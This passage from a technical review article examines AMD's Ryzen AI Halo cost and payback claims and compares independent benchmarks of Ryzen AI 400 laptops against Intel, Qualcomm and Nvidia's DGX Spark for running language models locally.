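AMD ran everything except the writing on the CPU. Many of these jobs consist of small independent tasks, so they finish sooner on a processor that can do more of them at once. The Halo's 16 cores run 32 threads, and the Spark's 20 Arm cores run 20. AMD's cores can also process more numbers per instruction. Each machine completed five runs, all of them valid:

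| Stage | Halo | DGX Spark |
|---|---|---|
| CPU preparation | 152.1 seconds | 229.9 seconds |
| of which embeddings and routing | 71.5 seconds | 139.6 seconds |
| Everything else, mainly writing | 159.5 seconds | 137.2 seconds |
| Whole job | 311.6 seconds | 367.1 seconds |

The 34% in the headline is the time saved in the preparation stage. AMD also reports that the saving for the whole job was smaller, at 15%, because the Spark was faster in the writing stage.

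The result depends on AMD's decision to run the embedding network on the CPU of both machines, although developers commonly run such networks on the GPU. Embeddings and routing account for 68 of the 78 seconds that the Halo gained during preparation. If this step had taken equally long on both computers, the Spark would have finished the whole job about 13 seconds ahead. AMD describes the two systems as optimally configured, which is hard to accept when the Spark's GPU was idle during its slowest preparation step.

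Keeping embeddings on the CPU is simpler, and the GPU may be busy with another request. AMD's wider point also holds, since preparation took about half of the Halo's time, which measuring tokens per second would not have revealed. But a test with 302 files and a fairly small language model gives the CPU a lot to do. The GPU would matter more for an agent that spends most of its time reading its own long notes and writing code.

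AMD also calculated that each board presentation costs 27% less on the Halo than on the Spark, 1.3 cents against 1.8. It spread the price of each machine over three years of continuous work and left out electricity. The Halo would produce about 300,000 presentations in that time. The saving falls to 15% if the $3,999 Asus replaces the Spark in the comparison, assuming the two run at the same speed.

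### Paying for itself

The claim of a six-month payback for the Halo rests on assumptions that AMD lists in a long footnote, which makes it possible to rebuild the sum:

1. The Halo reads 446 tokens per second and writes 36. The agent reads ten tokens for every one it writes, so each written token takes 10 ÷ 446 + 1 ÷ 36 = 0.05 seconds.
2. In eight hours of work a day, the machine reads 5.73 million tokens and writes 573,000.
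3. At the prices of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, the same work would cost $25.79 a day, or about $773 a month, the figure in Engadget's *AMD prices its Ryzen AI Halo PC at $3,999* (2026).
4. A steady 150 watts, day and night, at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour adds $16.20 a month for electricity.
5. The monthly saving is $757, and $3,999 ÷ $757 gives 5.3 months.

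Over three years the Halo costs $4,582 and the cloud service about $27,800. AMD based its claim of "up to 6x lower 3-year cost" on these totals, and still advertised it after the second Halo came out. Mujtaba (2026), in *AMD Claims Leadership Tokens/$ With Its Ryzen AI Halo Dev Platform*, reported similar totals from AMD's slides in May.

The arithmetic is correct, and the electricity estimate is on the high side. The weak point is the comparison in step 3. AMD doesn't name the local model in the footnote, but its May post compared Sonnet 4.5 with Qwen 3.6 35B, which uses only about 3 billion parameters per token. AMD argues that compact open models now compete with leading cloud models on many practical agent tasks. If that is true of a buyer's work, the buyer doesn't need Sonnet and could rent an open model from a cloud company instead, usually at a small fraction of Sonnet's price. The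 Halo would then replace that smaller bill, not the cost of Sonnet.

The next table varies the number of tokens and the cloud price, and keeps electricity at AMD's $16.20. The lowest cloud price, a tenth of Sonnet's, illustrates what a small open model might cost and isn't taken from any provider.

| Tokens per day | Sonnet 4.5 price | Half that price | A tenth of that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 million (AMD's assumption) | 5 months | 11 months | 5.4 years |
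| 3 million | 11 months | 2 years | 16 years |
| 1 million | 3 years | 7 years | Never |

AMD's six-month payback period is the best case in the table. Either change alone can stretch it to years, and with both, electricity costs more than the cloud service. The middle column is relevant even to people who need Sonnet, because Anthropic charges much less for input it has recently processed, and agents send the same files and instructions repeatedly. Reusing earlier input would also speed up the Halo, which would partly offset the discount's effect on the comparison.

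HardverFokusz.hu's *Elérhető az AMD Ryzen AI Halo fejlesztői platform* (2026) gives a price of $7,299 for the 192 GB version in November. At that price, with AMD's other assumptions unchanged, the payback period rises to almost ten months. The larger memory could hold a model closer to Sonnet in quality, but it would probably run more slowly and replace fewer cloud tokens per day.

Many people pay for subscriptions rather than by the token. Tech Times' *Local AI Inference Mini PC Now Runs 235B Models* (2026) gives the example of a developer who spends $440 a month on cloud subscriptions. A Halo that replaced all of them would pay for itself in a little over nine months. For someone with a single $20 subscription, the electricity cost AMD estimates would cancel out most of the saving.

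*AMD battles cloud AI, and the break-even point will shock casual buyers* (Udinmwen, 2026), an outside comparison, also found that savings depend on heavy use. It described a different AMD machine, with two Radeon R9700 graphics cards, that became cheaper than ChatGPT only above a certain level of monthly use. A team that bought it before reaching that level could lose more than $5,000 a year.

AMD makes more cautious claims about savings for companies than it does for the Halo. In August, AMD's *Cloud AI Costs Are Growing* (2026) promoted an online calculator that uses almost the same number of tokens per user per day. AMD said a fleet of 500 AI PCs that does all the work locally "typically" breaks even in under 24 months. For a fleet that does half the work locally, it projected savings of 40 to 60% over three years. The upper figure is odd because moving half the tokens off the cloud should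 save less than half the bill after the cost of the PCs, unless the PCs take over the more expensive half.

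## Independent tests of the laptops

AMD's headline speed tests compared the Ryzen AI 400 chips with Intel's. Reviewers also compared them with the 300 series and found little difference. The most detailed measurements come from the laptop review site Notebookcheck, which tested these machines:

| Chip | Machine | Power limit, burst / sustained | Memory speed (million transfers per second) | Main comparison |
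|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryzen AI 9 465 | Asus Zenbook S16 | 45 / 35 W | 8,533 | Ryzen AI 9 365 and HX 370, Intel, Qualcomm |
| Ryzen AI 9 HX PRO 470 | Dell Pro 7 14 | Not given | Not given | HX PRO 370 in a Lenovo ThinkPad P14s |
| Ryzen AI 9 HX 470 | Bosgame VTA-439 mini-PC | Not given | Not given | HX 370 in 14 machines |
| Intel Core Ultra X9 388H | Asus Zenbook Duo | 64 / 46 W | 9,600 | Ryzen AI 9 465, HX 370 and Max+ 395 |

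The chip may draw the burst limit for a short time and the sustained limit for as long as the work lasts.

### Why one chip gives different results

Tests of the new Zenbook S16 show that a simple comparison between chips can be misleading. Andreas Osthoff, who tested the laptop for Notebookcheck, reports in *The perfect everyday laptop with AMD Ryzen 400* that its Ryzen AI 9 465 scored 53% higher than the Ryzen AI 9 365 in the previous Zenbook S16. He used Cinebench R23, a 3D rendering test that uses all the CPU cores. But in Notebookcheck's *AMD Ryzen AI 400 Performance Analysis*, from January 2026, the same 465 was 4% slower in Cinebench 2024 than a 365 in a Lenovo Yoga Pro 7. Both chips have ten cores and a top clock of 5.0 GHz.

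Most of the difference comes from power. Asus limited the previous Zenbook to 33 watts, while Lenovo allowed its chip 60 watts in bursts and 54 sustained. The 33-watt limit can't explain the whole 53%, because an HX 370 in the previous Zenbook scored 44% more than the 365, even though it has only two more cores. The 365 machine was probably running at a lower setting during the test.

Each extra watt adds less speed than the last. When Notebookcheck raised the 465's power limit by 75%, from 20 to 35 watts, its Cinebench 2024 score rose by only 21%. A thin laptop can therefore come fairly close to a thick one in speed if its cooling can carry away the heat. When Notebookcheck repeated a rendering test on the Dell, the HX PRO 470's score soon fell by 17%.

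Memory speed matters most for the GPU. In the 3DMark Time Spy graphics test, the 465, with 12 graphics units, beat the 16-unit HX 370 in the previous Zenbook by 8%. The new machine's 14% faster memory and higher power limit more than made up for its having fewer units.

Windows can also distort a result by running a test on a slower core. In Cinebench R15, an old single-core test, Osthoff got 188 points from the 465 and 298 from the HX 370, although the two chips were almost equal in newer single-core tests. The 465's compact cores reach 3.3 GHz, about two-thirds the speed of its full-size cores, so Windows probably ran the test on a compact core.

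A fair comparison of two chips needs the same sustained power, equally fast memory, and enough cooling that neither laptop slows down. Both laptops also need the same benchmark version and comparable drivers, and battery life tests need matching screen brightness and battery size. Few reviews meet all these conditions, because reviewers get complete laptops and can't move a chip from one to another. Notebookcheck fixed the power limits in some of its tests and measured power use on an external monitor to exclude the laptop's own screen, but it couldn't equalise the memory.

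### Processor speed compared with the 300 series

The single-core results are the easiest to interpret, because one busy core rarely reaches a laptop's power limit. The 465 scored 115 points in Cinebench 2024, effectively the same as the 365, which scored 113.5 and 115.8 in two Lenovo laptops. The HX 470's top clock is 100 MHz, or 2%, higher than the HX 370's. In Notebookcheck's *Ryzen AI 9 HX 470 vs. Ryzen AI 9 HX 370*, the HX 470 was 4% faster on one core than the average HX 370 machine and about 3% faster than the fastest one.

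Reviewers got less consistent results with all cores busy:

| Comparison | Result for the newer chip |
|---|---|
| HX 470 mini-PC against the average HX 370 machine, all CPU tests | 7% faster |
| HX 470 mini-PC against an HX 370 in a Razer Blade 16, all CPU tests | Under 1% slower |
| HX PRO 470 in the Dell against HX PRO 370 in the ThinkPad, Cinebench R23 | 2% faster |
| The same two laptops, 7-Zip file compression | 3% slower |
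| HX 470 against HX 370 in LaptopMedia's ranking, Cinebench R23 | 4% slower |

The 7% lead reflects the Bosgame's cooling and power more than its chip. The fastest of the 14 HX 370 machines in that comparison scored 25% more than the slowest, a far wider gap than the one between the two generations. Differences between laptops also affect the ranking in LaptopMedia's *AMD Ryzen AI 9 HX 470*, where the HX 375 scored 10% less than the HX 370. Those two chips differ only in their NPU ratings, so the laptops must account for the gap.

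The Dell and the ThinkPad are easier to compare directly because both are 14-inch business laptops. In Notebookcheck's *Our first AMD Ryzen AI 9 HX Pro 470 benchmarks are in*, published in July, the Dell was only a few percent faster on average in multi-core tests, and its average score in the repeated rendering test was 2% lower than the ThinkPad's. The Dell's overall CPU rating was 7% higher, but the ThinkPad's rating includes another suspiciously low single-core result, in Cinebench R15, which exaggerates the gap.

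The HX 470 is therefore probably 2 to 4% faster than an HX 370 in an equally good laptop. Notebookcheck called it "essentially a rebrand" and recommended the HX 370 to buyers who want to save money. The HX 370 compares even better with the 465. At a 35-watt limit, the HX 370, which has two more cores, scored 1,022 in Cinebench 2024, 10% higher than the 465's 930. At 20 watts the two were level because there isn't enough power to make good use of the extra cores.

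The Zenbook's results in everyday programs were mixed. Compared with the previous model, which had the HX 370, it scored 52% higher in the office part of the PCMark 10 benchmark but 10% lower in the web test WebXPRT 4, and it took 57 seconds instead of 50 to convert 20 documents to PDF. A CPU with the same cores can't be 52% faster at office work, so a change in the benchmark or its software more likely caused the higher PCMark score.

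Only efficiency clearly improved. With one core busy, the 465 laptop produced 4.39 Cinebench points per watt, compared with 3.64 for the previous Zenbook with the HX 370 and 4.01 for a Lenovo with the 365. Notebookcheck credited improvements in manufacturing, which fits the "better binning" that More Than Moore described at the launch. But the measurement covers the whole laptop, so other new parts may have contributed to the 9 to 21% gain.

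### Graphics, memory and the NPU

The 465 and the 365 have the same GPU at the same clock speed. The 465 led by 6 to 8% in Time Spy and by 3 to 4% in the lighter version of 3DMark's Steel Nomad, and it was level or slightly behind in Fire Strike. Faster memory can explain gains of this size. But in the full version of Steel Nomad, the 465 led by 28%, twice what faster memory could explain. The most likely reason is a newer graphics driver.

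With the HX 470, the choice of machine again mattered more than the generation:

| Machine | Chip | Time Spy graphics score |
|---|---|---|
| Bosgame VTA-439 mini-PC | HX 470 | 3,750 |
| Asus VivoBook S 14 | HX 370 | 3,676 |
| Lenovo ThinkPad P14s | HX PRO 370 | 3,238 |
| Dell Pro 7 14 | HX PRO 470 | 2,639 |

The Bosgame was 42% faster than the Dell, although they use essentially the same chip. The best HX 370 laptop in the table was only 2% behind the Bosgame. Notebookcheck found the Dell's graphics slower than expected and didn't identify the cause. A tight power limit or slow memory could be responsible.

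Generating tokens with a language model consists almost entirely of reading from memory, so the memory measurements are the most useful part of these reviews for language models. The new Zenbook's memory is rated 14% faster than its predecessor's. In the AIDA64 test, Notebookcheck measured 9.6% more write bandwidth but only 3% more read bandwidth, 104 GB per second compared with 101. AIDA64 runs on the CPU. The GPU has its own path to memory and may gain more than the test shows, but a large speedup is unlikely.

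Cheaper laptops can lose far more memory bandwidth than the new series adds. RTINGS, another review site, tested an HP with the four-core Ryzen AI 5 430 and 16 GB of DDR5 memory in *HP OmniBook 5 16 (2026) Laptop Review* (2026). AMD's laptop chips support DDR5 modules at up to 5,600 million transfers per second, which gives 90 GB per second, compared with 128 GB per second for the soldered memory that the 430 also supports. A 4 GB model could therefore generate at most 22 tokens per second with DDR5 modules, instead of 32 with soldered memory. HP also sells the OmniBook with Intel and Qualcomm chips and with 8 to 32 GB of memory, so the results for one version may be a poor guide to another.

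The reviews don't show a benefit from the higher NPU ratings. The HX 475 is the only model rated at 60 TOPS, but Notebookcheck had no reviews of it on 22 May 2026, more than four months after the launch, and LaptopMedia's *AMD Ryzen AI 9 HX 475* has no benchmark scores. The 465 has the same 50 TOPS rating as the 365. The HX 470 is rated at 55 TOPS, 10% above the HX 370. In July, Notebookcheck reported no significant NPU gain for the PRO version of the HX 470, but the article's results don't include an NPU test, so this conclusion seems to be based on the specifications.

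AMD's own test remains the best evidence, and in it a chip rated 15% higher than Intel's scored 5% higher. On a slide about the HX 470, AMD also promised that Microsoft's Automatic Super Resolution, which uses AI to enlarge a game's image, would run on the NPU in 2026. AMD didn't present this as a feature of the 60 TOPS HX 475, so it isn't a reason to prefer that model.

### Intel's Panther Lake

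Panther Lake, which Intel sells as Core Ultra Series 3, is the main rival to the Ryzen AI 400 series. For Notebookcheck's *Intel Panther Lake Core Ultra X9 388H performance analysis*, the site set several chips to the same power limits and ran Cinebench 2024 on all cores:

| Chip | CPU cores | 20 W | 28 W | 35 W | 45 W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Core Ultra X9 388H | 16 | 794 | 959 | 1,043 | 1,136 |
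| Intel Core Ultra X7 358H | 16 | 738 | 900 | 997 | 1,100 |
| Ryzen AI 9 HX 370 | 12 | 760 | 927 | 1,022 | 1,107 |
| Ryzen AI 9 465 | 10 | 768 | 842 | 930 | – |
| Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | 16 | 717 | 981 | 1,108 | 1,339 |

(The Zenbook S16 couldn't cool the 465 at a sustained 45 watts.)

Intel's fastest chip led the HX 370 by only 2 to 5%, and the HX 370 was slightly ahead of the X7 358H at every setting. The HX 470 should do about as well as the HX 370 or a little better, so AMD's and Intel's best ordinary laptop chips are practically equal in this test. AMD had claimed a 30% multithreaded lead over the X7 358H. The table gives no evidence of a lead that large at equal power, though other programs or a higher power limit for AMD's chip could produce one.

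The table also shows that the laptop maker's power settings can account for part of the gap between chips. The X9 388H in the Zenbook Duo beat the 465 in the Zenbook S16 by 23% at their normal power limits, but by 12% with both chips at 35 watts.

Intel has a clearer advantage when only one core is busy. The X9 388H beat the 465 by 13% in Cinebench 2024 and by 7% in Geekbench. In its *Performance Index*, Intel claims up to 10% more single-core speed for its Core Ultra 9 386H than for the 465, also in Cinebench 2024. Single-core speed matters for programs that can't spread their work across many cores.

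AMD's largest deficit is in integrated graphics. In Time Spy, the 465 scored 3,688, behind even Intel's previous generation of GPUs. Two laptops and a handheld gaming PC with Intel's Arc 140V or 140T scored between 4,118 and 4,415. AMD's launch slides show the opposite, with the HX 470 averaging 12% faster in games than Intel's 288V, which has the Arc 140V. The HX 470 has a larger GPU than the 465, but it scored only 3,750 even in the Bosgame, so the disagreement probably comes mainly from the choice of tests. AMD used real games at low settings, and a GPU's rank in a synthetic benchmark doesn't always match its rank in games.

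Panther Lake's largest GPU, the Arc B390, widened the gap. Notebookcheck reported leaked game tests in which it beat the Radeon 890M, the GPU in the HX 370 and HX 470, by almost 100%, though a leak is weak evidence for an exact figure. After its own tests of Panther Lake, Notebookcheck called the graphics performance excellent and expected the platform to be the best for handheld gaming PCs in 2026. The leaked result doesn't apply to most of the range, because only a few Panther Lake models have this 12-core GPU or the 10-core version, and the rest have four graphics cores.

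### Battery life and Qualcomm

Power use gives an indirect comparison of battery life. With one core busy, the X9 388H laptop delivered 5.17 Cinebench points per watt and the 465 laptop delivered 4.39, so the Intel laptop needed about 15% less energy for the same work. With all cores busy and both chips at 28 watts, it needed 19% less. Components other than the chip may explain part of this gap, since the AMD laptop (Zenbook S16) drew 47 watts in total at that setting and the Intel laptop (Zenbook Duo) drew 43.

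These are heavy tasks, but a laptop on battery spends most of its time nearly idle. A chip that uses less energy under load may not use less while someone reads a web page, so Panther Lake's advantage in rendering doesn't prove that its laptops have longer battery life.

Reviewers disagree about whether the Zenbook S16's battery life has improved. Osthoff found that it had, but the overview of outside reviews in Notebookcheck's *Asus ZenBook S16 UM5606GA* lists a battery that "trails predecessor" among the drawbacks. Asus fitted a larger battery, raised the power limit and used a new touchscreen whose maximum brightness is about 19% higher in normal use and more than twice as high in HDR, a mode for high-contrast video. The brighter screen would shorten battery life in a test at full brightness but not in one at a fixed brightness, which could explain the disagreement.

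Notebookcheck's January figures for Qualcomm cover the first Snapdragon X generation, from 2024; the second was due in spring 2026. Even the older chips were more efficient than the 465 with one core busy. The Snapdragon X Elite in an Honor laptop delivered a third more performance per watt, and the smaller Snapdragon X Plus in a Microsoft Surface delivered 2.2 times as much. The 465 was faster in multi-core work, scoring 953 points, 3% more than the Honor and 32% more than the Surface. Notebookcheck expected the second generation to outperform Panther Lake, in which case AMD's position against Qualcomm would be weaker than these results suggest.

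### The Max+ 392 in a 14-inch laptop

Reviews of the Max+ 392 mostly cover the Asus TUF Gaming A14, a 14-inch gaming laptop without a separate graphics card. The chip has the same 40-unit GPU as the Max+ 395, but a small laptop may not be able to give it enough power.

In 91mobiles' *ASUS TUF Gaming A14 (2026) Review*, the 392 scored 10,862 in Time Spy. Three laptops with Nvidia's RTX 4060, a mid-range graphics chip with its own memory, scored 8,367, 10,626 and 11,120. Notebookcheck had tested the 395 at 80 watts in an Asus tablet PC, and it scored within 1% of an RTX 4060 laptop. Both chips perform about as well as a good RTX 4060 laptop in this benchmark, which suggests the 392 keeps nearly all of the 395's graphics speed, though the comparison is indirect because the two sites tested different machines.

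The CPU loses more performance than the GPU. Notebookcheck reported tests by the YouTube channel ETA Prime in which the 392 was about 25% slower than the 395 in multi-core benchmarks, which matches the 25% difference in core count. The gap in Time Spy was narrower, and because the overall score includes a CPU test, some gap would remain even if the GPUs were equally fast.

The power figure is less certain. 91mobiles describes the 392 as a 55-watt chip, but 55 watts is AMD's nominal setting, and manufacturers can choose anything from 45 to 120 watts. HotHardware's *AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 392 Puts Up Strong Fight Vs 7900X3D*, which covers a leaked result from the Chinese version of the same laptop, calls it unlikely that a 14-inch machine ran the chip at 120 watts. The actual figure was probably between 55 and 120 watts, so it would be wrong to conclude that the 392 matches an RTX 4060 laptop at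 55 watts.

Tom's Hardware compared the Asus with a Framework Desktop that has the 395, a 400-watt power supply and much better cooling, and expected those differences to affect the results. The laptop's settings can also affect the results. In *I really wanted to love the Asus TUF Gaming A14 (2026)*, Tom's Guide complains that an option needed for full graphics speed is hidden, so a reviewer who missed it would get lower scores. Tom's Guide also found that the laptop gets hot under load and has shorter battery life than the earlier A14.

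Reviewers disagree mostly because they compared the laptop with different things. PCMag, as quoted by Notebookcheck, called it "an unqualified success" as a demonstration of what a built-in GPU can do, but gave it only 70% because of the price. JustJoshTech compared it with the previous A14, which had an RTX 5060, and found the new one often performed worse. Ray tracing, which simulates how light travels through a scene, was especially slow. A separate graphics chip also has its own power budget, and the RTX 5060 in one of Tom's Hardware's comparison laptops can draw 115 watts by itself.

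The Max+ family is still well ahead of other built-in GPUs. In Tom's Guide's *We just benchmarked the Intel Core Ultra X9 388H*, a Ryzen AI Max+ machine ran three games at the highest settings 38%, 81% and 85% faster than the Panther Lake laptop. The article's table doesn't specify which Max+ chip it was. HotHardware's *Intel Core Ultra X9 388H Review* also included a Strix Halo system but noted that such machines cost much more than ordinary laptops.

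There is much less evidence about the Max+ 388's performance. LaptopMedia's *AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 388* lists no benchmark scores. Judging by its specifications, the chip should match or beat the 392 in games at the same power limit, because it has the same GPU and only one CPU chiplet.

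## Independent tests of the Halo against Nvidia's DGX Spark

The Halo was easier for reviewers to compare than the laptops, because the first Halo has only one chip and one obvious rival, Nvidia's DGX Spark. The Spark has the same 128 GB of unified memory in a box of about the same size. Its GB10 chip combines 20 Arm CPU cores with an Nvidia Blackwell GPU, and it runs only Linux. Dell, Asus and others sell machines with the same chip.

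The Halo reached shops in July 2026, and most independent tests date from around then. Tom's Hardware tested the Linux version with llama.cpp, a widely used open-source program for running language models. HotHardware's *Ryzen AI Halo Review* covers the Windows version, using Ollama, which is easier to set up. StorageReview used vLLM, which companies use to serve many people from one machine. Addison's *AMD Ryzen AI Halo First Look*, written for the testing firm Signal65, has the fullest set of figures. ServeTheHome's *AMD Ryzen AI Halo Developer System Review AMD Goes for Local AI* mainly compares the Halo with other Max+ 395 machines.

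| Reviewer | System on the Halo | Program or software | Requests at once | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware | Linux | llama.cpp | 1 | Dell with the GB10 |
| HotHardware | Windows | Ollama | 1 | DGX Spark, Apple Mac Studio |
| StorageReview | Linux | vLLM | 1 to 64 | DGX Spark |
| Addison | Windows | Vulkan and ROCm | 1 | DGX Spark |
| ServeTheHome | Linux | Not given | 1 | Other Max+ 395 machines |

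Addison's review is commissioned research, according to a note at its end. A client can influence a review's choice of tests and the wording of its conclusions, and the conclusions here are favorable to AMD. But the review's figures for long prompts are among the worst published for the Halo, so the client doesn't seem to have been able to leave out bad results.

### Token generation for one user

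Addison measured both stages of running a model, prompt processing and token generation, with five models:

| Model | Generation, Halo | Generation, Spark | Halo ÷ Spark | Prompt, Halo | Prompt, Spark | Halo ÷ Spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B (dense) | 28.3 | 29.3 | 0.97 | 570 | 1,946 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 4 26B (mixture-of-experts) | 53.3 | 50.1 | 1.06 | 1,113 | 2,762 | 0.40 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B (dense) | 13.0 | 11.9 | 1.09 | 274 | 806 | 0.34 |
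| Qwen 3.6 35B (mixture-of-experts) | 63.6 | 66.9 | 0.95 | 1,273 | 2,270 | 0.56 |
| GPT-OSS 120B (mixture-of-experts) | 56.2 | 57.8 | 0.97 | 809 | 1,818 | 0.45 |

(All speeds are in tokens per second.)

The two machines generate text at practically the same speed. The Halo was 1% faster on average, even though the Spark has 7% more memory bandwidth. The Halo was ahead with only two of the five models, although Addison wrote that it "matches or beats" the Spark across the board. AMD had claimed leads of 4 to 14% in its own short-prompt tests.

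The other reviews mostly agree. HotHardware found the machines close with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B and Qwen 3.6 35B, and described the Halo as very slightly ahead with a 4-bit Llama 3.1 70B. The 70B result doesn't help a buyer choose, since neither machine is pleasant to use with a dense model of that size. Even at 3 bits per parameter, both machines generated only six or seven tokens per second. Tom's Hardware considered the Halo's generation speed fine but slower than the Dell's.

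The clear exception is GPT-OSS 20B, which ran about 30% slower on the Halo than on the Spark in HotHardware's test. HotHardware noted that the difference in bandwidth is far too small to explain this. Software is the likely cause, because AMD's own test in December 2025 implied that the Halo was only about 4% slower with the same model, and Addison got nearly equal speeds with the larger GPT-OSS model. Ollama used ROCm on Windows, a combination that HotHardware lists among the Halo's weak points.

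The Mac Studio in HotHardware's test generated text faster than both the Halo and the DGX Spark with most models, because Apple's chip has much more memory bandwidth. But it had only 64 GB of memory, which ran out when it was given the 4-bit Llama 3.1 70B and a 64,000-token prompt. It then began using its drive as memory and did not start answering within five minutes.

### Measured speeds and the theoretical ceilings

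The next table compares the first Halo's ceilings with Addison's results and, for generation, with ServeTheHome's results on Linux as well:

| Stage and model | Ceiling | Measured | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, dense 27B at 4 bits | 19 | 13 to 14 | 68 to 74% |
| Generation, GPT-OSS 120B | 96 | 45 to 56 | 47 to 59% |
| Prompt processing, dense 27B | 1,100 | 274 | 25% |
| Prompt processing, GPT-OSS 120B, batches of 500 | 2,100 | 809 | 39% |

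Generation with the dense model comes close to its ceiling because the GPU reads the same parameters in the same order for every token, and memory delivers long, predictable reads efficiently. The true share is probably higher than 74%. If the file used about 4.8 bits per parameter, as many "4-bit" files do, the ceiling would be 16 tokens per second and the Halo would have reached more than 80% of it.

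GPT-OSS 120B uses a smaller share of the Halo's memory bandwidth than the dense model does because it reads less data for each token, so other work takes up more of the time. At full bandwidth, the Halo would read the parameters for one token in 10 milliseconds, but each token took 18 in Addison's test. The remaining time probably goes to choosing experts, starting many small jobs on the GPU and reading the parts of the model that OpenAI kept at higher precision. A few milliseconds of extra work make little difference to the dense model, which takes 77 milliseconds per token.

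In prompt processing, the GPU has to multiply large matrices without pause, and this is where the designs differ. The Spark's GPU has tensor cores for this work, and the Halo's GPU does it on general-purpose shaders. From Addison's figures for the dense 27B model, the actual computing speed is easy to work out at 54 billion operations per token:

Halo: 274 × 54 billion ≈ 15 trillion operations per second

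Spark: 806 × 54 billion ≈ 44 trillion operations per second

The Halo's theoretical peak is 60 trillion operations per second, so better software could make it much faster. But to match the speed the Spark has already reached, the Halo would have to run at 73% of its peak, which would be exceptionally high for a real program. Most of the gap will therefore probably remain.

### Long prompts

For a question of a few sentences, the difference in prompt processing is too small to notice. Addison also measured how long each machine takes to read a long text it hasn't seen before, known as a cold prompt:

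| Length of prompt | GPT-OSS 120B, Halo | GPT-OSS 120B, Spark | Qwen 3.6 27B, Halo | Qwen 3.6 27B, Spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 2.5 seconds | 1.2 seconds | 6.3 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| 8,000 tokens | 10.9 seconds | 4.4 seconds | 29 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 32,000 tokens | 1.0 minute | 21 seconds | 2.5 minutes | 44 seconds |
| 128,000 tokens | 9.1 minutes | 2.1 minutes | 21.7 minutes | 3.9 minutes |

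The Halo falls further behind the Spark as prompts get longer. With GPT-OSS 120B, its average reading speed drops from about 800 tokens per second on the shortest prompt to 240 on the longest, while the Spark's drops from 1,700 to about 1,000. The extra work comes from computing attention, which takes roughly four times as much computation when a prompt doubles in length. Software for the Halo apparently handles this step much less efficiently.

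Tom's Hardware found the same pattern on Linux, so Windows can't be the main reason the Halo processes prompts slowly. The longest prompts it tested led to waits of two to four minutes, which it thought could disrupt work with a coding assistant.

HotHardware, by contrast, judged the Halo's time to the first token to be competitive with prompts of 8,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. Its tests almost certainly didn't measure the time needed to process the full prompts from scratch. Llama 3.1 70B needs about 140 billion operations per token, so reading 64,000 tokens would take the Halo two and a half minutes at its theoretical peak and about ten minutes at a quarter of that speed. HotHardware's script times out after five minutes, yet the Halo finished. Ollama probably reused text it had processed in an earlier run, or cut the prompt short.

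Reusing processed text is also what happens in most real work with agents. An agent sends the whole conversation to the model at every step, but a program with prompt caching keeps the results for the earlier part and processes only what is new. Addison tested one such step, with 32,000 tokens already in the cache, 512 new tokens to read and 128 to write:

| | GPT-OSS 120B, Halo | GPT-OSS 120B, Spark | Qwen 3.6 27B, Halo | Qwen 3.6 27B, Spark |
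|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token | 1.3 seconds | 0.41 seconds | 2.9 seconds | 0.77 seconds |
| Generation, tokens per second | 43.3 | 38.5 | 11.6 | 10.7 |
| Whole step | 4.3 seconds | 3.7 seconds | 14 seconds | 12.7 seconds |

The Spark starts answering sooner, but with this much text in the cache the Halo generates text 8 to 12% faster. With either model, the Halo would finish first if the answer were longer than about 300 tokens. If the agent had to read a 4,000-token file instead of 512 tokens, the Halo would catch up only after about 2,500 tokens of output, assuming the reading time grows in proportion.

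A whole task combines both kinds of reading. Suppose an agent using GPT-OSS 120B reads 32,000 tokens of source code and then takes 50 steps like the one Addison tested. The Halo would need about 275 seconds and the Spark about 206, a quarter less. More than half of that saving would come from the first reading. The Spark's advantage would grow if the agent kept opening large new files and shrink if it mostly generated text.

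Tom's Hardware's earlier *Nvidia DGX Spark review* differs from Addison's on generation speed after long prompts. It found that the Spark was generally faster at generating text than a Corsair computer with the Max+ 395, "especially at long context lengths". Software for both chips changed between the two reviews, and the choice of Vulkan or ROCm can also affect the results, so a lead of around 10% in either direction shouldn't decide a purchase.

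### Many requests at once

StorageReview tested how the machines would do as small servers. When 64 requests arrive together, the GPU can read a set of parameters once and use it for all of them, so memory bandwidth becomes less of a limit and computing power matters more. That favours the Spark. The table gives the throughput of each machine, in tokens per second, with 64 requests in three mixes of reading and writing:

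| Model | 256 tokens in, 256 out | 8,000 in, 1,000 out | 1,000 in, 8,000 out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | Halo 222, Spark 701 | Halo 314, Spark 2,760 | Halo 127, Spark 305 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Halo 617, Spark 1,917 | Halo 881, Spark 3,672 | Halo 330, Spark 728 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | Halo 376, Spark 729 | Halo 362, Spark 1,663 | Halo 188, Spark 357 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | Halo 202, Spark 498 | Halo 164, Spark 540 | Halo 119, Spark 132 |
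| Llama 3.1 8B | Halo 407, Spark 1,330 | Halo 546, Spark 1,059 | Halo 235, Spark 263 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit format (FP4) | Halo 267, Spark 3,573 | Halo 457, Spark 2,713 | Halo 146, Spark 588 |

The Spark was about two to four times as fast as the Halo in 11 of the 18 runs. With GPT-OSS 120B and long inputs, it was 8.8 times as fast. Part of that gap comes from the Halo slowing down when overloaded, since its throughput was higher, at 427 tokens per second, with 32 requests. Compared with the Halo's best result, the Spark was about 6.5 times as fast.

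StorageReview's results include a 13.4 times gap with the FP4 version of Llama 3.1 8B, which is wider than the 8.8 times its conclusion gives as the widest. FP4 is a 4-bit floating-point format. The Spark's tensor cores can calculate with it directly, while the Halo's GPU has to convert the numbers to a larger format first. In the test with equal input and output, switching to FP4 made the Spark 2.7 times as fast and the Halo 34% slower. FP4 is therefore a poor choice for models that have to run in vLLM on a Halo.

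In two runs with long answers, the Spark led by only 11 to 12%. The GPU can't share conversation data between requests. With Llama 3.1 8B, a 9,000-token conversation takes up about 1.2 GB, so 64 of them take up 75 GB, compared with 16 GB for the model's parameters. The GPU has to read all of this for every round of tokens, so memory bandwidth is again the main limit, and the two machines have similar bandwidth.

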